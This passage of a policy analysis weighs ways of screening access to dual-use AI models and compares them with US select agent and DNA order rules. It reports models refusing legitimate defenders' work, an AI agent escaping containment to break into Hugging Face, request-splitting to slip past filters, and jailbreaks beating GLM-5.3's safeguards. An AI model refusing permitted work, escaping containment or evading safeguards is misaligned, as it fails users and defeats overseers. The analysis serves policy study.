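H also counts only the harm that access *adds*. Suppose a malign applicant could get a near-equal tool elsewhere and do $99 million of damage with it. H is then only $1 million, and the threshold rises a hundredfold to about 1%. But legitimate applicants can use the other tool too, which people who want looser screening often overlook. If it gives them 90% of the benefit, B falls to $1,000 and the threshold drops to about 0.1%. If it gives them 99%, the threshold returns to the original 0.01%. A substitute therefore justifies looser screening only if it serves attackers better than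 defenders. That is plausible in cybersecurity, because a thief can run whatever model works, while a hospital may need a lawyer's approval to use a foreign one and may have nobody who can set it up.

### Admit a small circle

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to only a few organisations mainly to give trusted defenders time to find flaws in critical software before attackers had anything similar. It expected other models to reach the same level, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues explain in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). They credit Project Glasswing's members with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities at an early count. By October the project had verified at least 129,000, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

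On this view, wrongful admissions are both more harmful and harder to correct than wrongful rejections. A screener can admit a wrongly rejected applicant a few months later, but nobody can undo an attack on a power grid. Dual-use capabilities also keep growing. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that two OpenAI models, working on their own, broke into a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The UK AI Security Institute's testers had hardened the network and had not planted an attack route.

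There is also reason to expect more misuse by the general public than by professionals. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) observes that any doctor knows how to poison someone untraceably and that many virus researchers know how to create a bioweapon. Very few of them do such things, because their long training teaches them a moral code along with the skill. AI gives the ability to people without that training. If this is right, p is higher for the general public than for established professionals, and using a list of known professionals is an easy way to keep it low.

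A list can also pick out the applicants with the most to gain. Suppose access is worth $10 million to a company whose software runs on hundreds of millions of computers. With H still at $100 million, the threshold for that company is about 9%, so the screener can admit it after very little checking. A village clinic where access is worth $10,000 must meet a standard roughly 900 times stricter. The clinic may be just as honest as the company, but it stays out because admitting it would bring little benefit.

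Restricting access by nationality needs a separate argument. In the dispute over the UK AI Security Institute, a US official said the administration wanted American systems to be secure before partners received new models. That reason concerns who should benefit first and doesn't depend on foreigners being more dangerous. A government may reasonably put its own country's systems first, but a developer that sells software worldwide has less reason to. Such a developer can favour limiting access to a small circle while opposing a nationality bar. Anthropic's small circle, Glasswing, came to include members abroad.

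Critics answer that the head start is short and that people without access lose more than time. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* reports that a Czech company, Aisle, used a smaller, cheaper model to reproduce Mythos's results in finding vulnerabilities. Aisle made up the difference with a better harness, the software that directs what a model does. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that in one set of tests the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. So attackers had a comparable model less than five months after Anthropic announced its own, and defenders still waiting for access by then had lost the whole head start.

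Supporters of the small circle can reply that the members' work protects people outside it. When a browser maker fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including clinics that never applied. This argument is good for widely used software but weak for a system that one organisation wrote for itself, or for an old program that nobody updates. And if the purpose of a small circle is a head start, the circle should widen once the head start is over. Anthropic did open Mythos models to more applicants in October, a few weeks after GLM-5.3 came out.

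### Verify widely and grade access

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues that a model cannot decide whether to answer a request from its text alone. For example, a vaccine designer might ask which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise, but so might someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. A safety system that sees only the words will refuse some honest users and answer some dishonest ones. Attackers can exploit this by splitting a request that the model would refuse into several innocent-looking ones.

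Wybitul's remedy is to check who is asking. The developer works with experts to sort sensitive topics into categories by risk, then decides what check, if any, each category requires. In pathogen biology, for example, basic knowledge might need no check, gene-editing protocols might need proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins might need a biosafety certificate. When the model produces an answer, the system classifies it and checks whether the user has the required credential. If the user lacks it and the classification is clear, the system refuses and shows the user which check to complete. In a borderline case, it might give the answer but keep a fuller log.

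Wybitul argues that verification can only help legitimate users when it applies to requests that models already refuse. They can accept the refusal as before or get verified and receive an answer. The argument is sound as long as developers don't use the new checks as an excuse to refuse more. However, Wybitul also wants checks on some material that is freely available now, because of the split-up requests, and those checks would burden legitimate users. To estimate this burden, Wybitul imagines a very crude system that demands verification for every question about pathogens. It would affect only 0.85% of all queries. For comparison, one existing safety filter wrongly refuses about 0.5% of queries.

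The 0.85% figure understates the burden on the people most affected. Most people never ask a chatbot about pathogens, so nearly all of the friction would fall on biologists and doctors, some of whom would face it every day. Wybitul puts the price of an identity check at under $2 per user, but that is a small part of the true cost. If the check wrongly rejects 5% of legitimate applicants and each rejected applicant loses $10,000, the average loss is $500 per legitimate applicant, or 250 times a $2 fee.

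Grading access has a clear advantage under the decision rule, because it lets the screener vary H. If a lower tier leaves out exploit writing, and its worst misuse would do $1 million of harm, the threshold for that tier is about 1%. Even without screening, the share of malign applicants in the earlier example, 1 in 500, is well below this, so the developer could open the tier to everybody and screen only for the higher tiers. OpenAI's Daybreak has a similar structure, although individuals must pass an identity check even for its lower tier. Some supporters go further and argue for "differential access", in which developers try to give defenders a lasting advantage over attackers. Such a developer would seek out useful defenders and help them adopt the tools, as well as checking those who apply.

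The main weakness of this approach is that people differ in how much evidence they can produce. The higher tiers rely on certificates and references because a passport is little evidence of what someone intends. Some countries issue no equivalent of the certificate a developer asks for, so an honest researcher there will be rejected for lacking one, like the thin-file applicants in the earlier example. Wybitul concedes this and suggests that developers work with regional authorities and, in the meantime, approve such people manually.

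Manual approval is slower and more expensive, but it may well be worth the money. If a review costs $100 and access is worth $10,000 to a legitimate applicant who would otherwise be rejected, reviews pay for themselves when they rescue more than 1 in 100 of the people reviewed, provided that they don't admit more malicious applicants. But the developer pays the $100, and someone else gets most of the $10,000. Supporters also point out that an identity check can help without measuring intentions, because it leaves a record for investigators, which should deter some people from attempting misuse.

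### Let institutions vouch

A university knows far more about its own virologists than an AI company can learn from a form. *Know your scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) builds on this fact to propose a screening system for AI tools that design proteins and other biological molecules. No current method can reliably determine from a new design whether it would be harmful, so a filter on the output will miss real dangers and block harmless work. The proposed system therefore borrows from banks' know-your-customer (KYC) checks and focuses more on the user. It has three tiers, and every user is subject to all of them.

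Tier I controls entry. A researcher applies to their own institution, which confirms their identity and role, considers what they want the tool for and checks government lists of sanctioned people and organisations. The host, the company or laboratory that runs the tool, keeps a list of institutions it trusts and admits the people they approve. It may ask more of an institution when the tool is more dangerous. Feldman and colleagues suggest that signs of a trustworthy institution include a biosafety committee, federally funded research, a clean compliance record and an existing relationship with the host. An institution may also sponsor an outsider, such as a visiting scholar or an independent researcher, if it vets and takes responsibility for them. A start-up can also find a sponsor, or perhaps pay a third party to vouch for it.

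Tier II screens the tool's output. Software compares each new sequence with those of known pathogens and flags close matches, and the host may freeze a flagged result until someone reviews it. If a researcher developing an influenza vaccine generates a sequence resembling an influenza protein, the reviewer will see that it fits the stated purpose and let the work continue. The reviewer will look further if the same sequence comes from someone who said they were studying mitochondria.

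Tier III monitors each user over time for repeated flags or drift from the declared research. A person must review the case before the host suspends anyone, ideally together with the user's institution, which can judge whether the activity fits the user's other work.

The penalties fall on institutions as well as individuals. A university that repeatedly vouches for people who break the rules can lose access for all its staff. Hosts would also share a list of the people and institutions they had removed, so that someone removed from one tool could not move to another.

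*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), gives institutions a smaller role. It matches the checks on a user to the tool's risk and to how the user gets access. A user may download the whole model or send requests through an application programming interface (API) to a model that stays on the developer's computers.

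| Risk of the tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2. Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3. Medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4. High | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

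To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. To show a reason, they also need firmer proof of identity, such as a video call or government ID, and some sign that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications or conference talks. To check a specific project, the developer would look at grant documents or speak to a colleague of the user who knows the plans.

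As an example of medium risk, Carter and Butchello give a model that designs variants of a gene therapy virus that escape a patient's immunity. A biologist with a university email address could use it through an API, but would have to prove their identity and give a reason before downloading it. API access never requires stricter checks than downloading, because the host can monitor users and cut them off, whereas nobody can recall a downloaded model. In the decision rule, hosting lowers H, so the screener can accept a higher p. Hosting also helps people without powerful computers, so in this case it improves both security and access.

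Vouching should in principle help thin-file applicants. The screener in the earlier example failed 23% of them because their records were patchy, and an employer who works with them every day can fill the gaps. But institutions can have thin files too. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that measures of legitimacy tend to favour well-resourced, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, "particularly in the Global South". Feldman and colleagues suggest signs of trust with the same bias, such as US federal funding or an existing relationship with an American host, which a laboratory in Kampala is unlikely to have.

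Sponsors may also be hard to find. A university that sponsors an outsider bears much of H, because it risks its standing with every host, and receives hardly any of B, so many universities would sensibly refuse. Feldman and colleagues treat a refusal as further evidence that the person is risky. This seems a mistake, because a refusal will often reflect only the university's caution, and an independent researcher could look dangerous simply because nobody had a reason to help. The shared list of removals could also harm people unfairly, because one host's error would count against a person at every other host. Feldman and colleagues would limit the list to documented offences such as misrepresentation, but they would let each host design its own appeals process.

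They reply that there are few independent researchers to worry about. A protein design is of little use until someone tests it in a laboratory, and people with access to a laboratory nearly always have an affiliation. This is fairly persuasive for biology, but not for cybersecurity, where a skilled person can do serious work alone with a laptop. It also doesn't help a scientist whose affiliation the host does not recognise. Carter and Butchello's approach would serve that scientist better, because it considers several kinds of evidence and, at the lower levels of checking, accepts a reasonable explanation where the usual proof is missing. Some experts they interviewed wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a human to make the judgement instead of an automated check.

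Vouching can also fail to stop misuse. Feldman and colleagues accept that a determined state could set up a front institution and that an insider with real credentials could misuse a tool slowly enough to escape notice. They think vouching is most useful for deterring people who act alone.

### Narrow the gate or remove it

In July 2026 an autonomous agent built with OpenAI technology escaped its containment and broke into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models. Leading American models refused to help Hugging Face analyse data from the attack because they could not tell a defender from an attacker, so the company used GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026). Hugging Face co-founder Clement Delangue concluded that "all defenders (not just a few selected ones) everywhere need more powerful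 models". Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, called it "an asymmetric disadvantage" to restrict legitimate defenders while attackers still have capable models.

Other security teams have had similar trouble. The letter *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes how Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused a team's requests to scan its own software for flaws. In *The safety penalty*, security researchers at Cisco Talos use that term for the lost time and blocked work, and advise organisations to record how often models refuse them and to plan around it. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that companies selling security products are planning around refusals by combining several models and running open-weight ones on their own machines.

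This movement both strengthens and weakens the case for a strict gate. A defender who leaves for an open-weight model still gets much of the benefit, so the wrongful rejection does less harm than it seems to, which under the decision rule favours stricter screening. But neither the developer nor anyone else can then see what that person does, so a developer with a strict gate may be left monitoring only the people who were easiest to trust. Leaving also takes skill. Hugging Face works with AI models for a living, while a small bank that gets the same refusal may have no second option. GLM-5.3, for example, has 320 billion parameters, which makes it far too large for an ordinary office computer.

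People who write about poorer countries worry most about those who have no alternative. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warned in early June that most governments, central banks and organisations could come to depend on American firms for their cybersecurity. Glasswing has grown since then, but its members come from a little over 15 countries, which still leaves out most of the world. FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide to Mythos* asks whether the protection will reach the microfinance lenders, mobile-money operators and small banks that serve people on low incomes. It cites a ransomware attack in July 2024 on a single technology provider in India, which disrupted payments at nearly 300 small institutions and left customers unable to withdraw cash or pay digitally. Shared suppliers complicate the case for limiting access to a small circle. Each of those banks might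 look too unimportant to admit, but a flaw in the provider's systems affected all of them at once.

Neither Chatham House nor FinDev Gateway asks AI developers to drop their restrictions. Chatham House wants countries outside the two superpowers to share information about threats and negotiate with the companies together, while FinDev Gateway mostly poses questions. Z.ai proposes a bolder remedy. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, it argues that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, rather than leaving a few closed-model companies in control of them.

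Even Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and gave selected security partners access in a controlled setting, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with the lasting registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable models. So Z.ai and Anthropic disagree partly about how long a head start should last.

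Fasano and colleagues argue against Z.ai's later release of GLM-5.3. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards in place. They conclude that the release gave malicious actors significantly more capability, although they accept that it also helps defenders. Anthropic sells a competing product, but others can easily test this finding because anyone can download the model. A developer that screens users too loosely can tighten its screening later, but Z.ai cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

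Defenders of open release can cite the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who, according to Blanco, found no serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights. This is some evidence that H is smaller than people feared, but not strong evidence, because attackers rarely reveal which tools they use and a major intrusion can go unnoticed for longer than a month.

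A middle course is to gate only what people cannot already get. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A separate evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), is consistent with this. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June, had cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. If the gap stays near this size, a developer could keep its checks on its newest model and relax them on each older one after roughly half a year, with little loss of security. Wrongly rejected defenders would then wait months for a given capability instead of going without it. But they would always be behind the members,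 so they would have the weaker tool whenever a new kind of attack appeared.

The analyst Shrenik Kothari told Reuters that AI companies should move from blanket refusals to "controlled capability allocation" without abandoning safety. Something close to this happened with Hugging Face, which OpenAI brought into its trusted access programme within days. OpenAI said it was helping the company's teams improve their defences. A well-known company in the news could get such help quickly, but others would need to be verified before an emergency, since few victims of an attack can wait even two days for a review.

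### The facts that would settle it

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much weight a government should give to foreigners' safety, but much of it is about factual questions that evidence could in principle settle.

The case for screening by nationality or affiliation depends on whether these traits predict misuse once the screener knows everything else about the applicant. If they add nothing to what an individual check would reveal, screening by them rejects honest people for no gain in safety. If they do predict misuse, even a small difference in p can move a whole group across the threshold, because H is in the hundreds of millions.

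Wide verification depends on how well the checks work for people with few records. A check that wrongly rejects 5% of honest applicants everywhere is a nuisance, but one that wrongly rejects 2% in rich countries and 30% in poor ones would leave defenders exposed where they have the least help. Vouching depends on whether institutions would sponsor outsiders, and whether small institutions could get onto the hosts' lists.

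The argument for a small circle depends on rejected applicants losing little. That may be true if members' patches reach everyone quickly, but not if attackers mostly target old or local systems that no member has reason to fix. The argument for open release holds only if attackers gain little, which depends on how soon attackers would have had a similar tool anyway and how much more they can do with it than defenders can.

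Who bears the consequences of each error also matters. If a screener suffers consequences for every wrong admission but never for a wrongful rejection, it will gradually restrict access to a small group, however the other questions are answered, and no one outside will have the figures to show that it has gone too far.

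## Does screening fall hardest on small institutions? Laboratories and DNA orders

For more than twenty years, the United States has required institutions to vouch for scientists who want to work with dangerous pathogens such as anthrax or Ebola. A registered institution must put the scientist's name forward, and the government checks both. The government publishes yearly figures, so we can compare the number of people it turned away with the number of institutions that left or never joined.

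### How a laboratory gets permission

Congress passed the first rules after a supplier accepted a false letterhead. *Pathogen Security* (Morse 2015) describes how Larry Wayne Harris, who had microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria in 1995. The supplier would sell only to an established laboratory, so Harris faxed forged papers that gave a home address as the laboratory's. Staff became suspicious only when Harris called to complain about slow delivery and described the planned experiments. Congress made the rules much stricter after letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001. The FBI later identified the sender as Bruce Ivins, whom no check on affiliation would have stopped because he had been a researcher at an Army laboratory for 30 years.

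Under the current rules, an institution applies to the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run together. The application describes the building, the pathogens and the planned work, and lists everyone who will have access. Inspectors visit to confirm the details, and the programme issues a certificate once the institution meets every requirement.

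Each person on the list must also pass a security risk assessment, in which the FBI searches electronic records for any of the grounds that make someone a "restricted person" in law. An approval lasts three years. The law bars anyone who:

- is under indictment for, or has ever had a conviction for, a crime that carries more than a year in prison
- is a fugitive from justice
- uses controlled drugs unlawfully
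- is in the United States illegally
- has a formal finding of mental incapacity or a past commitment to a mental institution
- is a national of a country that the State Department lists as a repeated supporter of terrorism, unless they are a permanent US resident
- left the armed forces with a dishonourable discharge

Officials can also refuse someone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power.

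For most applicants, the FBI checks for a match with the list and does not estimate how dangerous the person is. Someone with a twenty-year-old fraud conviction may be no threat, and in that case barring them would be a wrongful rejection even though the FBI had applied the law correctly.

About half of the registered institutions hold "Tier 1" agents, those most open to deliberate misuse, such as Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium. Since 2012 these institutions have also had to judge for themselves whether each person is suitable, and keep assessing them after they start work. This comes closest to vouching, because the institution must answer for someone's character as well as their job.

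### Few people barred, many institutions gone

The table gives the programme's figures for five recent years.

| Year | Institutions registered at year end | People approved at year end | Approvals granted in the year | People barred | Institutions that withdrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 247 | 8,360 | 3,835 | 27 | 7 |
| 2021 | 233 | 8,367 | 4,057 | 22 | 14 |
| 2022 | 234 | 8,516 | 3,861 | 16 | 2 |
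| 2023 | 226 | 8,599 | 2,796 | 17 | 7 |
| 2024 | 230 | 8,902 | 4,210 | 18 | 3 |

The number barred was highest in 2019, when the Federal Select Agent Program turned away 27 people, 18 of them for a past conviction. Over the five years it barred 100 people and granted 18,759 approvals, so it barred about 1 in 190. Even if all 100 were harmless, the false rejection rate at this step was only about 0.5%. (The true figure is slightly higher, because the programme counts a person approved at two institutions twice.)

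Appeals are weak evidence of how many of the 100 were harmless. In 2023 three people appealed and one won, according to the Federal Select Agent Program, and in 2024 four appealed and none won. An appeal challenges the finding that someone is a restricted person, so it can correct a mistaken record but can't help a harmless person who meets the definition.

The programme barred 35 people in 2023 and 2024, most of whom had a conviction or were in the country illegally. None was barred for being a national of a listed country, probably because laboratories know the rule and do not put forward the people it excludes. The nationality rule may therefore keep out far more scientists than the count of restricted people suggests.

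The pattern is different for institutions, whose number on the register fell 21%, from 291 at the end of 2015 to 230 at the end of 2024. Morse puts the number at over 400 at the end of 2012. From 2016 to 2024, 78 institutions withdrew, and the yearly totals imply that only about 18 joined.

Very few of the institutions that apply are formally denied. Between 2021 and 2024, 22 applications from new institutions to the Federal Select Agent Program ended. The programme approved 13, including three in 2022, and recorded one denial, in 2021. Applicants withdrew at least five, and the remaining three ended in 2022 without approval. Recorded denials were less than 5% of the total, but 9 of the 22 applications, or 41%, did not lead to registration. Two institutions that applied in 2019 waited until 2024, when one was approved and the other withdrew.

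If each of the 78 departing institutions had only five approved staff, the withdrawals affected 390 people. The programme bars between 10 and 30 people a year, or 90 to 270 over the same nine years, so the withdrawals probably ended more people's access than the FBI's checks did. But many of the withdrawals were not wrongful rejections. Institutions that left in 2023 and 2024 said they no longer needed the pathogens. In 2015 and 2016, the reasons for leaving included a change of research focus, a transfer of the work to another institution, and a wish to reduce paperwork.

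### Which institutions leave

The programme publishes the type of each institution but not its size. Dividing the number of approvals by the number of institutions gives a rough idea of size.

| Type | Institutions, end of 2024 | Share of all institutions | Approvals per institution | Withdrawals, 2023 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 82 | 36% | 43 | 2 |
| State and local government | 66 | 29% | 15 | 1 |
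| Commercial | 39 | 17% | 31 | 6 |
| Federal government | 31 | 13% | 89 | 0 |
| Private non-profit | 12 | 5% | 63 | 1 |

The programme says that each type of institution has made up a consistent share of the total since 2015, so each type has lost roughly a fifth of its institutions. If the rules were mainly driving out small institutions, the share made up of state and local laboratories should have fallen.

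Companies leave more often than other registrants. They made 6 of the 10 withdrawals in 2023 and 2024, and the only registration the programme revoked in those years was also a company's. But companies also join more often. For their share to have held steady, four or five of the seven new registrations in 2024 must have been commercial. This looks more like ordinary business turnover than exclusion.

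These averages could still hide a loss of small institutions within each type. The number of approved people per institution rose from 34 in 2019 to 39 in 2024. This could be because smaller institutions were leaving or because those that stayed were hiring.

*Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, 2018) gives the best account of why laboratories leave. It draws on interviews with researchers, safety staff, companies and public laboratories about the rules introduced in 2012 and 2017. The sample is too small to estimate how common each problem was, but the interviews explain how the problems arise.

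Many of the costs are fixed, so they weigh more on an institution with few staff. Since 2017, for example, a laboratory has had to prove that its method of killing a pathogen works before it can treat the samples as safe. Berger and colleagues report that this cost about $100,000 for two of the less hazardous agents and could reach several million dollars for a large collection. Spread over the average state or local laboratory's 15 approvals, $100,000 comes to about $6,700 per approval, compared with about $1,100 at the average federal institution.

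A building's layout also affects the cost of vetting. A university can keep its Tier 1 agents in one room and give only a few people access. Public health and veterinary laboratories often cannot, because their staff share open space and test for many diseases in the same rooms. They would have to enrol nearly everyone, at a cost that can exceed $2,000 a person. Several laboratories gave up their Tier 1 status or their whole registration largely for this reason.

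Small drug companies have mostly avoided these costs by paying contract research organisations, which run registered laboratories for hire, to do the dangerous experiments. The contractors charge more to cover the cost of following the rules, and the government, which funds most of this work, ends up paying. At least one large drug company made the same choice and closed some of its own select agent laboratories, so size alone does not explain who leaves. The institutions that struggle most pay for their own security and cannot pass the cost on. They include veterinary laboratories, whose buildings are 40 years old on average, and universities.

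When a veterinary or public health laboratory stays off the select agent register, other people lose as well. Some veterinary laboratories stopped testing for select agents because they feared fines for paperwork mistakes, and the loss of that testing could delay the discovery of an outbreak. Unregistered laboratories can also still encounter these pathogens, which can turn up in any sample. Of the 945 workers who received medical follow-up in 2024 after a possible exposure, 876 worked at unregistered institutions.

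### Whom an institution will vouch for

Supporters of vouching expect institutions to use what they know about their staff to help people whom an outside screener would find hard to assess. The interviews suggest that institutions may do the opposite when vouching is slow or costly.

Berger and colleagues found that the FBI's check took one to a few months for US citizens but could take much longer for foreign nationals, largely because records on these thin-file applicants were missing or hard to obtain. The FBI eventually approves nearly all applicants, but until then they can enter the laboratory only with a constant escort, so they can do little or none of the work they were hired for. Research grants have deadlines, and an employer may have to pay a salary for months before the person can do the job. Some laboratories therefore stopped hiring foreign nationals. One large veterinary laboratory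 decided not to register, partly because it often employed the spouses of foreign students as technicians.

None of these people would appear in the programme's count of 100 restricted persons. A scientist whom the FBI would have approved after eight months may never get the job offer that starts the check. The institutions interviewed said the rules had not stopped them from hiring skilled people, so the loss fell more on the individuals they passed over than on the institutions.

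Because they worried about safety and legal liability, most institutions also required visiting scientists to go through the host's own programme, even if the visitors already had approval at home. Many cut back or ended their visitor programmes. This made it harder for people at institutions with no registered laboratory to use one elsewhere.

Fear of punishment makes institutions even more cautious. The 2017 rule on inactivating samples set no exact standard of proof, and several university safety committees, not wanting their institution to seem careless, either refused to approve a method or demanded extremely strong evidence. Nearly a year later, several virus laboratories still had no approved method. A committee that expects blame for every lapse, and no credit for research that goes ahead, has good reason to be this cautious.

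Even people with excellent credentials can wait a long time for clearance. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the Army's infectious disease institute, told Grant in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that clearance for its highest-security laboratory took about a month in 1998. By the time of the interview, newcomers easily waited six to nine months just to enter the laboratory one level below, where they train. The Army adds its own rules, including psychological and medical tests, so these waits are probably close to the worst case.

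Scientists in the field still support vetting. In a survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of researchers said the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the FBI check as the most effective part of the system. But surveys like this reach people who got through vetting and are unlikely to reach those who left the field in frustration.

### Did the laws make research less productive?

In 2010, M. Beatrice Dias and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published the best-known attempt to measure the harm. They collected papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002, excluding those the laws would not affect, such as review articles. They compared the number of papers with the research funding recorded in two databases, one from the National Institutes of Health and one from the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation. As a control,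 they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the select agent rules do not cover. Morse gives the results.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* reports a "two- to five-fold" increase in the cost of a paper. That range is not adjusted for *Klebsiella*, which also became more expensive to study. If we divide by the increase for *Klebsiella*, the cost of a paper rose about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

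Even the adjusted figures do not isolate the effect of the laws. After the anthrax letters, the government spent much more on research into possible weapons, and Morse points out that the study did not consider what kind of research the money paid for. Experiments on monkeys in a high-security laboratory cost far more than work in a dish, and universities were also charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Morse works for the CDC, which helps to run the select agent programme, but the objection is a good one. The same laws covered anthrax and Ebola, yet the increase for anthrax was more than twice as large, as we would expect if much of it came from the surge in anthrax funding. Ebola laboratories may also have had tight security already and so had less to change.

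Vetting can explain only part of any effect the laws had. Elizabeth Casman, who led the research, told Grant that scientists complained mostly about paperwork, such as recording the exact volume of a sample each time they moved it between containers. Laboratories also had to pay for cameras, guards and walls. A laboratory whose staff all passed the FBI check on their first day would still have had to do the paperwork and pay for the security.

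The study found that research on the two pathogens spread to more institutions, the reverse of what critics of the laws might expect. The total number of papers rose markedly, and new scientists entered the field, though many did not stay. Collaboration with foreign scientists declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. The new money probably attracted institutions faster than the rules drove them away. The study appeared in 2010, before the rules for Tier 1 agents and the steady fall in registrations after 2015, so it does not show whether the newcomers lasted.

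Two observations from Berger and colleagues' interviews come closer to isolating the effect of the select agent rules. The tuberculosis bacterium needs a high-containment laboratory, as many select agents do, but it is not on the list. Several universities kept hiring people to study organisms like it while hiring few or no select agent researchers. And when the government added the SARS virus to the list in 2012, many scientists closed their research programmes on it, although the virus was no harder to handle than before. These are recollections from a small number of interviews, and they concern the whole package of rules. Still, they suggest that listing an organism was enough to make capable people stop working on it.

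### Ordering DNA

Someone who cannot get a pathogen from a registered laboratory might try to build part of one from synthetic DNA. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains that the select agent rules cover genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, and DNA that encodes the working form of a listed toxin. For viruses, the rules cover only whole genomes. A customer can therefore order a shorter piece of a dangerous virus without registering, and the DNA manufacturer has to decide whether to sell it.

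Most orders match no known pathogen, and for these the company usually only needs to confirm who the customer is. If there is a match, the company should find out what the DNA is for and whether the customer is a genuine scientist. The US government's voluntary 2010 guidance suggests looking up the customer's past research, or contacting their biosafety officer or supervisor.

A virologist at a large university can satisfy a check like this in an afternoon. A start-up with three employees may have no biosafety officer, and its founders may have published nothing because they are protecting an invention. A community laboratory, where members of the public pay to do their own biology, may rely on a volunteer for safety. An independent scientist has no supervisor for the supplier to call. A researcher at a university in a poorer country may have a biosafety officer, publications and a supervisor,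 and still look suspicious because everyone there uses free email accounts instead of the university's unreliable system. These differences have little to do with what the customer intends, but the supplier has a reason to ask, since Harris got plague bacteria using only forged stationery.

The supplier's costs make the problem worse. Suppose it earns $50 on a typical order and a follow-up check takes $100 of staff time. The supplier recovers that cost after two orders, and a university department might place hundreds. If a customer with few records takes three times as long to check, the supplier needs six orders to break even. A student group that wants one gene won't place six, so the supplier's cheapest response is to decline the order or ignore the email.

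Suppliers have no general duty to report how many customers they reject, so there is no equivalent of the select agent programme's yearly count. We therefore cannot tell how much more often community laboratories fail these checks than universities do.

Competition gives rejected customers some protection that applicants to a licensing agency lack, because a rival supplier that is better at recognising honest start-ups can win their business. But a rival can also win business by checking less, and malign customers will look for a supplier that does. Shared checks would be a better solution. If one trusted body examined a start-up and ten suppliers accepted the result, a $300 check would cost each supplier $30. The body would need to accept several kinds of evidence, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework for biological AI tools does, or it would wrongly reject the same honest start-ups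 on behalf of all ten suppliers.

### How much carries over to AI

Small organisations should find it much easier to join a trusted access programme for AI than to register a laboratory, because an AI user needs no guarded building, alarm system or inspection. Those were the costs that Berger and colleagues' interviewees mentioned most. A small testing firm may still have to produce certificates and a client reference.

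The low rate of formal refusal does not carry over to AI programmes either. By the time the FBI sees a name, an employer has interviewed the person, decided that they need access and probably left out anyone obviously ineligible. An AI programme that accepts applications from anyone with a paid plan has no such filter. It will receive more malign applicants and more honest ones with little on record, so a refusal rate as low as 0.5% would be surprising. Laboratory figures also provide almost no information about people without an institution, who matter much more in cybersecurity than in work with live pathogens.

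Institutions that have to choose whom to put forward for AI access seem likely to behave as the laboratories did. A large company will have more security staff than the 75 or 25 users Anthropic allows in its upper two tiers, so it will probably favour permanent employees whose checks are quick and leave out contractors, visitors and recent arrivals from abroad. Some proposals for biological AI tools would also cut off a whole university if its members repeatedly broke the rules. That would deter careless vouching, but it might also make universities too cautious, judging by how their safety committees have responded to a vague standard with penalties attached.

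Small drug companies, such as vaccine makers, can pay contractors to run experiments without registering laboratories of their own. Similarly, a hospital can buy patches from a security product that runs a restricted AI model in the background, without applying for access to the model itself. Start-ups and public laboratories may not be able to afford these options.

An AI developer that counted only its own refusals would miss most of these people. To find them, it would have to ask member organisations how many of their staff wanted access and how many they put forward, and ask organisations that never applied why not.

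## Do low refusal rates mean few are lost? Export licences and the June 2026 order on AI models

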